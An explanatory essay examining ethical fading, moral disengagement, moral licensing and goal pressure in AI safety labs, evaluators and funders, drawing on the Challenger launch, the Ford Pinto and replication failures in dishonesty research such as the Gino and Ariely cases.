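# Ethical fading and mission-driven rationalization inside AI safety organizations

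## What is ethical fading, and how can it be told apart from lying or an honest change of mind?

Ethical fading happens when people stop seeing the ethical side of a decision, so that it looks like a purely business, technical or strategic choice. Business-school researchers Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick introduced the term in *Ethical Fading* (2004). Scholars of behavioural ethics, the study of how people actually make moral choices, have since used it to explain misconduct by people who think of themselves as decent, mostly in ordinary companies. The idea applies just as readily to organizations that exist to prevent a catastrophe. In artificial intelligence, these include companies that say they build advanced AI in order to make it safe, groups that test those companies' systems, and donors that fund much of the surrounding work.

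Critics have accused some AI safety organizations of breaking promises, hiding facts or cutting corners. The remedy depends on whether the alleged conduct was a lie, a case of ethical fading or an honest change of mind. A lie needs to be exposed, while someone who cannot see the ethical question needs another person to raise it. Someone who changed course for good reasons may only need to announce the change better.

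### How the question disappears

Tenbrunsel and Messick argued that people often don't weigh profit against principle at all. People first sort a decision into a category, and once they have classed it as a business, legal or personal matter, they don't apply their moral principles to it, however sincerely they hold them. Tenbrunsel and Messick therefore expected ethics training to help only a little. Training should help more under the view they rejected, in which executives weigh the two and choose profit, because it would give principle more weight.

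Tenbrunsel and Messick drew here on their earlier experiment, in which participants played a social dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect. Most players saw the choice as an ethical decision when nobody monitored it, but as a business decision when a surveillance system checked whether they cooperated. Players who saw an ethical decision cooperated significantly more. This suggests that monitoring does not always improve conduct.

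Tenbrunsel and Messick name four "enablers" of the self-deception behind ethical fading. The most familiar is euphemism. A manager who calls layoffs "rightsizing" directs attention to the balance sheet and away from the people losing their jobs, and an accountant who calls a treatment "aggressive" avoids calling it "illegal".

The slippery slope works through repeated small steps. Someone rounds a sales figure up, next quarter counts a contract expected to close on Monday, and a year later counts contracts that nobody has signed. Each step seems similar in kind to the one before. *Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) reports an experiment in which "auditors" approved or rejected other people's guesses about the money in a jar, and earned more by approving high ones. Over 16 rounds, the guesses rose either gradually or abruptly to the same suspicious level, and auditors were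 twice as likely to approve the final guesses after a gradual rise. Max Bazerman ran the experiment with Francesca Gino, and journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers over doubts about the data, so this experiment should not carry much weight alone.

People who misjudge what caused a wrong can blame it on someone else. A sales manager blames the employee who misled a customer and never looks at the bonus scheme that rewarded the deception. Omissions also make people feel less responsible. A consultant who notices that a client has misread the contract and says nothing feels less responsible than one who misstated the terms, though both clients are equally misled.

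The last enabler is the limit of one's own viewpoint. People judge how they affect others by imagining themselves in the other person's place, so they can miss that the other person would react differently. For example, a team leader who enjoys working weekends might announce a weekend sprint and honestly believe that nobody minds.

Researchers treat ethical fading as part of bounded ethicality, the idea that people systematically depart from their own values without knowing it. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, explain fading largely as a matter of timing. Before a negotiation, people predict that they will act on principle. During the negotiation, they ask what makes sense for them at that moment and lose sight of the ethical question just when it could change what they do. Afterwards, they consider the ethics again but remember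 having behaved better than they did.

The evidence for this is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Experiments do show that circumstances change behaviour. Players are less generous in a game labelled "Wall Street" than in a "community" game with identical payoffs, and negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more than negotiators who could win $1. But a calculating liar would also lie more for $100. Rees and colleagues acknowledge that others explain that finding as rational choice, and they propose only that fading might also explain it. They cite a better test, by Kern and Chugh in 2009, in which negotiators facing a loss lied more than those facing a gain, but only under time pressure. This suggests that the lying was more reflexive than planned. Even in that study, nobody observed that negotiators had stopped thinking about the ethical question.

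### Three neighbouring ideas

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence and arguments in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. It doesn't require an ethical question; a football fan can do it when judging a penalty. According to Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, a manager who hired someone is less likely than others to notice the new employee's ethical lapses, particularly when the lapses improve results. The bias can affect even basic beliefs. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes a study in which people's belief about whether a voice was their own depended on whether they felt good or bad about themselves at the time.

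Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off self-condemnation. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) claims that moral standards restrain people only when activated, and lists eight ways people prevent that. They can make an act look better by justifying it morally, giving it a sanitized name or comparing it to something worse. They can obscure their own part in it by pointing to orders from above or spreading responsibility across a group. They can also play down the harm, dehumanize the victims or blame them for what happened.

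All eight occur in workplaces. *The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as "what we are doing is not as bad as what our competitors do", and the complaint that nobody can say how the organization makes its decisions, so nobody can be held responsible for them. *How unethical practice is normalized*, a Dialogue Review article by two of the same researchers, gives the example of calling price fixing "stabilizing markets". In the researchers' largest study, of 3,050 workers in 113 organizations, those who saw their organization as morally disengaged were more likely to act unethically on its behalf and to keep silent about wrongdoing. The study relied on workers' own perceptions of their organization, so some of that link may run the other way, because people who already bend rules have a reason to say that everybody at their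 workplace does.

Bandura thought the most effective mechanisms were those that redefine the act itself. A high moral purpose removes guilt and lets people take pride in conduct they would once have condemned. He was especially wary of justifying harm by its results. The person predicts that gentler means will not work and that the harm will prevent a greater one, and both predictions are uncertain and open to bias.

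Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, distinguishes ethical fading from moral disengagement by awareness: in fading, a person never notices the ethical issue, while in disengagement they notice it and argue it away. The distinction is useful but blurred. Both theories include euphemism, and a meta-analysis of moral disengagement at work found that it was associated with misconduct partly through lower moral awareness, which is supposed to be the mark of fading (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*). The same study found that disengagement was associated with more guilt and shame after the misconduct, so people who argue away a scruple apparently still feel it. Codreanu also claims that fading is a precondition of disengagement, which is hard to reconcile with her own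 definitions, because someone who never noticed an issue has nothing to argue away.

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The cause was the failure of O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between segments of the booster rockets. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, although engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

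The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that since December 1982 NASA had classed the booster seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after a flight came back with an eroded secondary seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it six times in a row, and each safe return made the damage look more tolerable.

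By the eve of the launch, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers who wanted to stop. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, was one of four company officials who overruled the staff engineers. He told the commission that he had always had to defend a decision to proceed before, but that this time "we had to prove to them we weren't ready" (UPI, 1986).

Vaughan took up the case expecting to find misconduct. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that about halfway through a year of reading testimony she realized she had made "a tremendous mistake", because the actions she had thought were violations were consistent with NASA's rules. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission had reached a harsher conclusion, that managers knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to tell senior officials. The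 two readings are partly compatible, since managers can sincerely believe that a risk is acceptable and still fail to tell the people above them who need to know about it.

Deliberate fraud differs from all of this because the person knows that a statement is false and intends others to rely on it, as Bernard Madoff did when he faked the returns of a vast investment fund. Rees and colleagues contrast him with the professionals who recommended the fund. As an example of fading, they quote a trader who recalled that everyone knew such steady gains were statistically impossible, but "You'd stop yourself from wondering." This can be read at least as easily as wilful blindness, since a person who stops himself from wondering has noticed something to wonder about. Bandura describes officials who leave obvious questions unasked for this reason. Many of the hard cases fall somewhere between failing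 to notice a problem and choosing not to look for one.

### The organizations and their shared belief

A safety-branded lab is a company that builds advanced AI and gives safe AI development as a main reason it exists. The leading examples are OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Both sell products, raise large sums from investors and compete with each other, so they face the same goal pressure as other firms. Goal pressure is the push to cut corners that comes from targets, deadlines or competition.

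An evaluator is an outside organization that tests a lab's models or checks its safety claims. Examples are METR, a nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Evaluators often need a lab's cooperation to access its models.

A funder is a foundation, donor or donor adviser that pays for AI safety work. The best known is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was another large funder until it collapsed in 2022.

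These groups share the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that a fairly small number of people could make this less likely through their choices. Many at the labs also believe that someone will build the technology anyway, so careful people should lead its development. These beliefs may be true, but the stakes are so high that anyone who accepts them can cite them as a powerful reason for almost any decision.

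Much of the early money and staff came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and its practice of comparing causes by their expected results led some members to focus on rare but enormous risks. Critics say the practice invites naive consequentialism, which means judging each act by one's own estimate of its results without allowing for error, bias or the value of keeping rules. Leading EA writers have also warned against this way of reasoning.

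AI safety organizations do not fit the standard account of ethical fading perfectly. In the textbook cases, profit crowds out ethics. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel discuss the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions. By their account, Ford's executives compared the cost of a redesign with the cost of lawsuits and went ahead with the existing design. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel "suspect" that few if any of the executives thought they were making an unethical choice. People at an organization devoted to preventing catastrophe, however, may talk about ethics all day. When fading happens there, a moral aim crowds out a smaller and more immediate duty, such as keeping a promise to an employee or being candid with the public.

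That pattern is called mission-driven rationalization, which means justifying conduct one would otherwise condemn by its supposed benefit to an important cause. At first it resembles Bandura's moral justification more than fading, because people see the problem and argue about it. It also differs from moral licensing, the hypothesis that doing something good makes a person readier to do something bad afterwards. But it could turn into fading if people make an exception for the mission so often that they stop seeing it as an exception and no longer argue for it.

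### Five checks

Outsiders cannot inspect a state of mind, but they can often inspect a promise and what became of it.

1. Did the organization state a commitment? A contract term or a published policy is one. A hope that an executive voiced in an interview usually is not.
2. Did it break the commitment, or revise it openly before it applied? A company that announces in March that it will test its products less from June has changed its mind, perhaps wrongly. A company that tests less in June and edits the policy in July has broken its word.
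3. Did the people who relied on the commitment know? These may be employees who took a job because of it, or donors, customers and governments. A quiet edit to a web page hardly counts as telling them.
4. Did the reason given serve the interest of whoever gave it? Convenient reasons are sometimes correct, so a yes proves nothing. It does tell the reader how hard to press on the argument.
5. Does the ethical question appear in the record of the decision at all? The record means minutes, messages and testimony, preferably from the time.

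If an organization honestly changed its mind, one would expect it to have revised the commitment before departing from it, told the people concerned, and left some written record that somebody considered what those people were owed. Documents indicate lying when they show that people believed one thing and publicly said another. Ethical fading is more likely when a commitment lapsed without notice and the documents discuss only schedules, cost or strategy. If they discuss the mission at length and the promise only briefly, rationalization is a better guess.

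The checks give a mixed answer for Challenger. NASA had committed to a launch constraint, which Mulloy routinely waived. The waivers fall between a plain breach and an open revision, because they were routine but the senior managers who approved the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone had known, but the Presidential Commission found otherwise. Everyone with a schedule to keep had a reason to favor flying. The readiness review papers for that flight, several inches thick, don't mention the O-ring problem. This looks much more like normalization of deviance than fraud.

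The fifth check is probably the most informative, but it is also the easiest to misread. A gap in the written record can mean concealment, because lawyers advise clients to keep awkward matters out of writing. It can also mean that people talked in person, or that there was no real ethical question to discuss.

A weakness of the theory is that a sincere denial of wrongdoing fits ethical fading and innocence equally well. Anyone who treats the denial as a symptom of fading makes the charge impossible to refute, and should say what evidence would count against it.

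Before interviewing anyone, Vaughan worked from documents written at the time, because she expected hindsight to distort what people told her. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she had 122,000 pages of NASA material. She told Columbia Magazine that the commission, with the same kind of access, had misread a NASA manager because it did not understand the language people there used. Outsiders judging an AI company usually have far less evidence: court filings, leaks, official statements and the accounts of former employees, nearly all from people with a stake in the dispute.

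Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe a study, again with Gino among the researchers, in which readers compared two scientists. They condemned a scientist who restored excluded data to a drug trial, and whose drug killed patients, more harshly than one who invented data but whose drug proved safe. Other readers, who weren't told the outcomes, judged the scientist who invented data more harshly.

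The cases are also few, and people study them because something went wrong. Six shuttle flights under Mulloy's waivers returned safely. If the next one had too, there would have been no commission and no book, and the same conduct would have left almost nothing to examine. A handful of scandals can therefore show how a slide into misconduct happens, but not how often organizations with the same pressures and beliefs keep their promises.

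## Does doing good make people feel entitled to do wrong, and can this research be trusted?

Moral licensing is the hypothesis that doing a good deed makes a person more likely to do a bad one later. Psychologists have tested it many times by giving some people a good record and others none, at random, and comparing how they behave afterwards. Random assignment lets them check whether the good record causes the worse behavior, which a handful of scandals can't show. If the hypothesis is true, it should worry AI safety organizations more than most, because their staff can always count their work on preventing a catastrophe as a good deed.

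The moral licensing effect now looks much smaller than the early studies suggested, and it may not exist when nobody is watching. A data scandal has also discredited some of the best-known findings in research on dishonesty.

### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms, which *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes. In one, a person earns moral credits by doing good and spends them on a lapse, knowing that it is a lapse. Xiao and colleagues compare this to buying a carbon offset, which compensates for the pollution but doesn't make it any less harmful.

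Moral credentials change how a later act looks. One researcher observed that restaurants were more likely to turn away a Black couple for breaking the dress code if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason. The earlier refusal presumably reassured the staff that the later one would look fair.

The difference matters for ethical fading because it affects whether people notice a lapse. Someone at a lab who thinks "we've done so much for safety that we can skip this test" is using credits, and still sees that skipping the test is a lapse. If they instead think "people like us would never skip a test carelessly, so this must be a sensible decision," they are relying on credentials and may no longer see any lapse.

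In the classic 2009 experiment on credits, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked American students to copy out nine words and then use them in a short story about themselves. Some students got words for good traits, such as "generous", others got words for bad traits, such as "greedy", and the rest got neutral words, such as "keys". The researchers then asked everyone to pledge a small sum to charity. Students who had written about their good traits pledged less than the neutral group. The researchers thought those students already felt moral enough and so felt free to be stingy. However, the students had only written flattering things about themselves and hadn't done a good deed.

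Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the classic work on credentials in 2001. In their second study, participants chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. Four were always White men. The fifth was clearly the best applicant and was a White woman, a Black man or another White man, depending on the group. Most participants in the first two groups therefore picked a woman or a Black man just by picking the best applicant. Participants then considered a second job, which either seemed to call for stereotypically male traits or was in a workplace hostile to Black people. Those who'd had the chance to pick the woman were more willing to say the stereotypically male job suited a man, and those who'd had the chance to pick the Black man were more willing to say the job in the hostile workplace suited a White person.

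### A shrinking effect

By 2015 the evidence for moral licensing looked solid. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, expressed in standard deviations, which measure how much people vary. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.31 means that about 62% of people with a good record behave worse than the average person without one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Even taken at face value, then, licensing would change behaviour only a little, and other causes would account for most of it.

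The true effect is probably smaller. The average study had about 81 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, reaches statistical significance only when the measured effect is about 0.44 or more. If journals prefer significant results, they will mostly print overestimates. Blanken and colleagues did find that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones.

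Sachdeva's experiments were smaller still, with 14 to 17 people in each group. In the charity experiment, the gap between the flattered group and the neutral group was d = 0.62, but the margin of error ran from -0.11 to 1.35, so the data were compatible with no effect. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues reran the work in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), with 105 Dutch students, 150 Dutch students and 940 Americans online. None of the three found licensing. Pooling them with the original studies gave d = 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

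Roughly half the participants in these replications ignored the instructions, for example by writing about somebody else. But licensing didn't appear among those who followed them either.

Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalyzed the pooled data in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* They found coding mistakes, including an effect of about 0.5 that an earlier meta-analysis had entered twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. They then corrected for missing studies in two ways. One method looks at whether small studies report bigger effects than large ones and extends the trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error, which gave d = -0.05. The other estimates how much less likely studies with non-significant results are to be published and adjusts for that, which gave d = 0.18.

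Effects between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with the results of both methods. Kuper and Bott suspected that even 0.18 was too high, because researchers in this field often treat "marginally significant" results as support. When they allowed for that, the second estimate also fell to about 0.05 or lower, though they hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

Monin and Miller's work has fared only slightly better. A multi-site project with 3,134 participants repeated their first study, which gave people the chance to reject sexist statements. It found an effect of about d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 among men in the original. The original researchers replied in *Be careful what you wish for* (2016) that their theory had predicted only an overall effect, and that the difference between men and women had surprised them too.

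Xiao and colleagues then repeated the second study, the one with the five applicants, as a registered report. In this format reviewers approve the methods before anyone collects data, so a disappointing result can't easily go unpublished. With 932 participants, the effect for race was close to zero (d = 0.02 to 0.08). For gender, the effect was in the opposite of the predicted direction (d = -0.50 to -0.38), as people who'd had the chance to pick a woman favoured men less afterwards. Chambers (2024), the paper's editor, called this "a resounding non-replication" in the verdict *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

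Reviewer Štěpán Bahník offered a possible defense of the original study. Participants twenty years ago may have felt that they were choosing the star applicant despite the applicant's sex or race, while participants now may feel that they are choosing the applicant because of it. Nobody has data on how the original participants saw their choice, so this remains a guess.

To address the concern that replicators might have chosen weak studies, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature and reran them with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, moral consistency, in which good behaviour leads to more good behaviour, and the remaining 72% showed neither.

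The consistency results may be more important. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that the early meta-analyses included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. That left out the many "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which people who agree to a small charitable request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. Across 217 effects, Ferguson and colleagues found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating (g = 0.25; Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples). The foot-in-the-door effect was larger, at 0.44 in the opposite direction. The cheating result is more relevant to misconduct, but it comes from the literature in which other teams found strong publication bias.

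### When somebody is watching

The best case for moral licensing now depends on who can see the behaviour. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, analysed 115 experiments with more than 20,000 participants. They sorted the studies by whether participants were alone, near other people without interacting with them, or dealing directly with an observer, for example by reporting their answers to the experimenter.

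| Situation | Effects | Participants | g before correction | g after correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Others present, no interaction | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Direct contact with an observer | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 is respectable. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, it means about 70% of people with a good record would behave worse than the average person without one. If the effect depends on being watched, that would also explain much of the replication trouble, because many of the failed replications ran online, where nobody watches. Donnelly's random sample was entirely online. Even the Dutch students in the laboratory filled in paper questionnaires at separate desks or in cubicles.

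But the result is fragile. It rests on 546 people, about 50 per effect, and publication bias distorts small studies the most. Only 11 effects were available, which is little data for a statistical correction. Plausible values range from 0.00 to 0.79, and one of six checks with different statistical assumptions didn't support the effect. Nobody randomly assigned studies to have an observer or not, so they may differ in other ways that matter. Rotella and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and that only large, pre-registered experiments could establish the cause.

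If the result is right, the effect that remains after correction concerns reputation. The correction leaves almost no evidence for the usual worry about people with a mission, that they privately feel virtuous and so grant themselves exceptions. Rotella and colleagues speculate that a good name is harder to build than to keep, so someone who already has one can behave slightly worse without losing it.

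A lab known for safety would then be most tempted to lapse in fairly small ways, with people who already trust it. It might shorten a round of testing, or give a friendly official a vaguer answer than it once would have. This account gives no reason to expect a flagrant breach, because that would put the lab's reputation at risk.

Observers may also make such lapses easier by excusing them. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research in which people condemned a hit-and-run or an affair less when they knew the culprit had previously helped the homeless. Subordinates also put up with more abuse from supervisors who had behaved morally before. If donors, journalists and officials judge a safety-branded lab the same way, they will give it the benefit of the doubt in the areas where its reputation is best. That would be a problem even if nobody inside the lab felt entitled to do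 wrong.

The experiments compare people who have just shown some virtue with people who haven't, under the same conditions of observation. Because they don't compare watched people with unwatched ones, they can't show that outside scrutiny makes organizations behave worse. A lab could behave better under scrutiny than in secret and still allow itself small lapses in front of observers it had already impressed. If anything, the finding is a reason to include at least some observers whom the lab's good works don't impress.

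It is hard to generalize from these experiments to a company. The participants and observers were strangers, and the good deed usually came shortly before the temptation. In a company, the safety researchers who earn the good reputation are often not the people who decide when to release a product. Some psychologists report "vicarious" licensing, in which people feel entitled to do wrong because their group has done good, but Kuper and Bott excluded those studies as a different phenomenon, so their correction doesn't cover them. A lab's critics can also compare its statements over years, which an experimenter who meets a participant once can't do. A field experiment on corporate social responsibility comes closer to a real workplace, but its setting still differs from the board of an AI company.

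### The field's own misconduct

The main problems in licensing research have been small samples and selective publication, which can occur without fraud. There has been fraud elsewhere in research on dishonesty.

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign an honesty pledge at the top instead of the bottom. This fits the theory of ethical fading, since signing first reminds people of ethics just before they are tempted to lie. Moving the signature also cost almost nothing, which made the idea attractive to governments and companies. The paper's most impressive evidence came from a car insurer, whose customers reported driving about 10% more miles when they signed at the top than when they signed at the bottom. Admitting to more miles can mean a higher premium, so the higher figure seemed to show that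 they were being more honest.

In 2020 the same five researchers, with two colleagues, reported that they could not replicate the effect. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog on which three behavioural scientists check published data, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance figures. The supposed customers were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000, a pattern that fits a random number generator better than real drivers. The journal retracted the paper that year. Ariely, who had supplied the insurance data, denied fabricating them.

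Data Colada later alleged that someone had separately tampered with data in one of the paper's laboratory studies, which Gino had run.

It was one of four studies in the case against Gino, then a star professor at Harvard Business School. Harvard received the allegations in 2021, investigated, and put her on leave in 2023. She denies misconduct and sued both Harvard and the bloggers. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024), one of the bloggers she sued, compared the public dataset of a 2020 study with the one Harvard's investigators had identified as the original, and judged Gino's main explanation for the differences "extremely implausible". Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025.

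In November 2026, federal judge Myong Joun dismissed all eight of Francesca Gino's remaining claims against Harvard without a trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Joun held that no reasonable jury could find that Harvard had acted "dishonestly or without a reasonable basis" (quoted in Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*). Joun also stressed that the ruling did not decide whether Gino had committed research misconduct.

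The case isn't over. In late November, Gino asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim, arguing that he had applied the wrong legal standard. She also says Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

Harvard has its own defamation claim pending, which alleges that Gino gave the university a falsified dataset to clear her name. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes the forensic evidence for this. Harvard's expert found the disputed file on a 2024 copy of Gino's laptop but not on a 2021 copy. The computer's file catalogue dated the file to 2010, but the file's own metadata gave its last save as September 2023, eight days before Gino announced she had found it. The expert concluded that someone had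 manually backdated the file. Gino stands by her account of it. Simonsohn is another of the bloggers she sued. Harvard has also asked the court to sanction Gino for allegedly destroying evidence, but the court has not yet held a hearing on that request.

Whatever the courts decide, the affair suggests that a colleague's misconduct can be hard to notice. Bazerman, who studies how people overlook wrongdoing, was Gino's friend and co-author. *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake-up call* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that he was shocked when she was accused of falsifying results in one of their joint studies.

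Another famous finding failed to hold up, though without any such drama. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published an experiment in which students tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read. The students then solved number puzzles for money, and some groups reported their own scores, which nobody could check. In those groups, students who had recalled books inflated their scores, while those who had recalled the Commandments apparently didn't. Many took this to show that even a brief moral reminder keeps people honest.

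Bruno Verschuere, Ewout Meijer and their collaborators repeated the experiment in 2018, and their main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants. Among people who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments reported solving an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those who had recalled books. This difference was tiny and not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

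### Which findings survive

Neither Gino nor Ariely worked on the two classic licensing experiments, and most research on ethical behaviour is unconnected to them. Some of the remaining research is solid, though it is less exciting than popular books on dishonesty promised.

One such finding is that most people lie less than they could get away with. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 experiments with more than 44,000 people. Participants privately observed something like a die roll and earned more by reporting a higher number. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This fits the view that people care about being honest, or at least about looking honest, and cheat within limits. It doesn't show whether those who cheat fail to notice that they are cheating, as ethical fading would require.

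The link between moral disengagement and misconduct in Ogunfowora and colleagues' meta-analysis also holds up, though it is unclear which comes first. Several meta-analyses over four decades support the foot-in-the-door effect, which suggests that a first good act often leads to another. This is mildly encouraging for a safety organization, because its staff's sacrifices are at least as likely to make them more careful as to make them careless.

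The evidence supports at most a small moral licensing effect, except possibly when people are being watched. The effect is too weak to explain a particular broken promise. A critic who says that a lab broke its word because its staff felt they had earned the right to do so needs evidence from that lab, such as a message in which someone made that argument.

The reminder studies are no longer reliable evidence, so an organization can't assume that a signature at the top of a form, or a line about its mission at the start of a meeting, will keep people thinking about ethics when it matters. Separate studies have tested more demanding honesty oaths, in which people commit to specific conduct.

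## Do targets, deadlines and competition push people to cut corners?

A target can make some people dishonest, at least when nobody seems to be checking. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) describes a classic experiment in which 154 undergraduates played seven rounds of a word game. In each round, they had one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters. Some students were told only to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words a round, which about one in ten students had reached in a pilot test. A third group had the same goal and received $2 for each round in which they reached it.

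The students then checked their own words against a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had reached nine. The experimenters left the room. Students in the paid group took their winnings from an envelope of cash, and everyone put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so lying looked safe. But an extra round had used different letters for each student, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

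| Instruction | Students | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Even in the paid group, more than two-thirds of students never overstated their results. Those who did had usually just missed their goal. Students with goals who lied in some rounds and admitted falling short in others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly.

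Money mattered less than one might expect, since the difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant. But the evidence that an unpaid goal causes cheating is weak. That effect was statistically significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The combined result for both goal groups would still be significant under the stricter two-sided test.

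This experiment is better evidence of lying than of ethical fading, though it is often cited in discussions of ethical fading. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that many of the false reports were "calculated lies". Students without a goal understated their results about as often as they overstated them, as careless people would, while students with a goal mostly overstated theirs. In the paid group, all but one of the students who took unearned money first ticked a box claiming they had earned it. Students who had lost sight of the ethical question would have had little need for that pretext.

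Repeated targets may be worse. David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez gave 159 undergraduates a series of tasks with different patterns of goals, and high goals produced more cheaters, as Quartz reported in *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*. The researchers' explanation was that chasing one hard goal after another drains people's self-control, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business in *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016). That explanation is shaky, because a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no sign that using self-control wears it down.

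### The dispute over goals

In *Goals Gone Wild*, several of the same researchers made a much broader case against targets (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). They compared goal setting to a prescription drug that managers hand out as if it were harmless. They accepted that specific, difficult goals improve performance, as hundreds of studies had found, but argued that goals also encourage cheating and risk-taking and make people overlook whatever the goal leaves out.

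The last of these is the closest to ethical fading. In one experiment they cite, students proofread a paragraph with both grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told to correct one kind. A launch date might similarly draw attention away from safety testing, as OpenAI's critics say it has.

"Goals Gone Wild" relies heavily on scandals as evidence. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car mechanics a sales quota of $147 an hour, and the mechanics met it by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Employees of the disk-drive maker MiniScribe shipped bricks to customers to meet shipping targets. Ford's managers wanted the Pinto to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and according to the paper, they signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed.

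Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most closely associated with goal-setting theory, were furious and accused the critics of poor scholarship and relying on anecdotes, according to CBS News. They responded to the word-game experiment by asking, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They added that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

In their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded that the finding that goals lead to cheating was not typical. But they argued that most goal experiments could not have found cheating because they give participants no opportunity to cheat. That is a good answer to the charge that the effect is rare, but it doesn't show that the effect is common. Much of the direct evidence had also come from the same few researchers.

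Locke and Latham had a point about the anecdotes. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz examined the Pinto case in 1991 and found that Ford had prepared its notorious cost-benefit memo for federal regulators. The memo estimated the costs and benefits of a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers for American cars generally. It did not record a decision about the Pinto's vulnerability to rear-end collisions. Ford may still have sold a car it should have fixed, but the best-known evidence of how its managers thought doesn't show what people usually say it does.

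### When a fine becomes a price

A small penalty for cheating can do more harm than no penalty, according to experiments reported in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999). These experiments helped inspire the theory of ethical fading.

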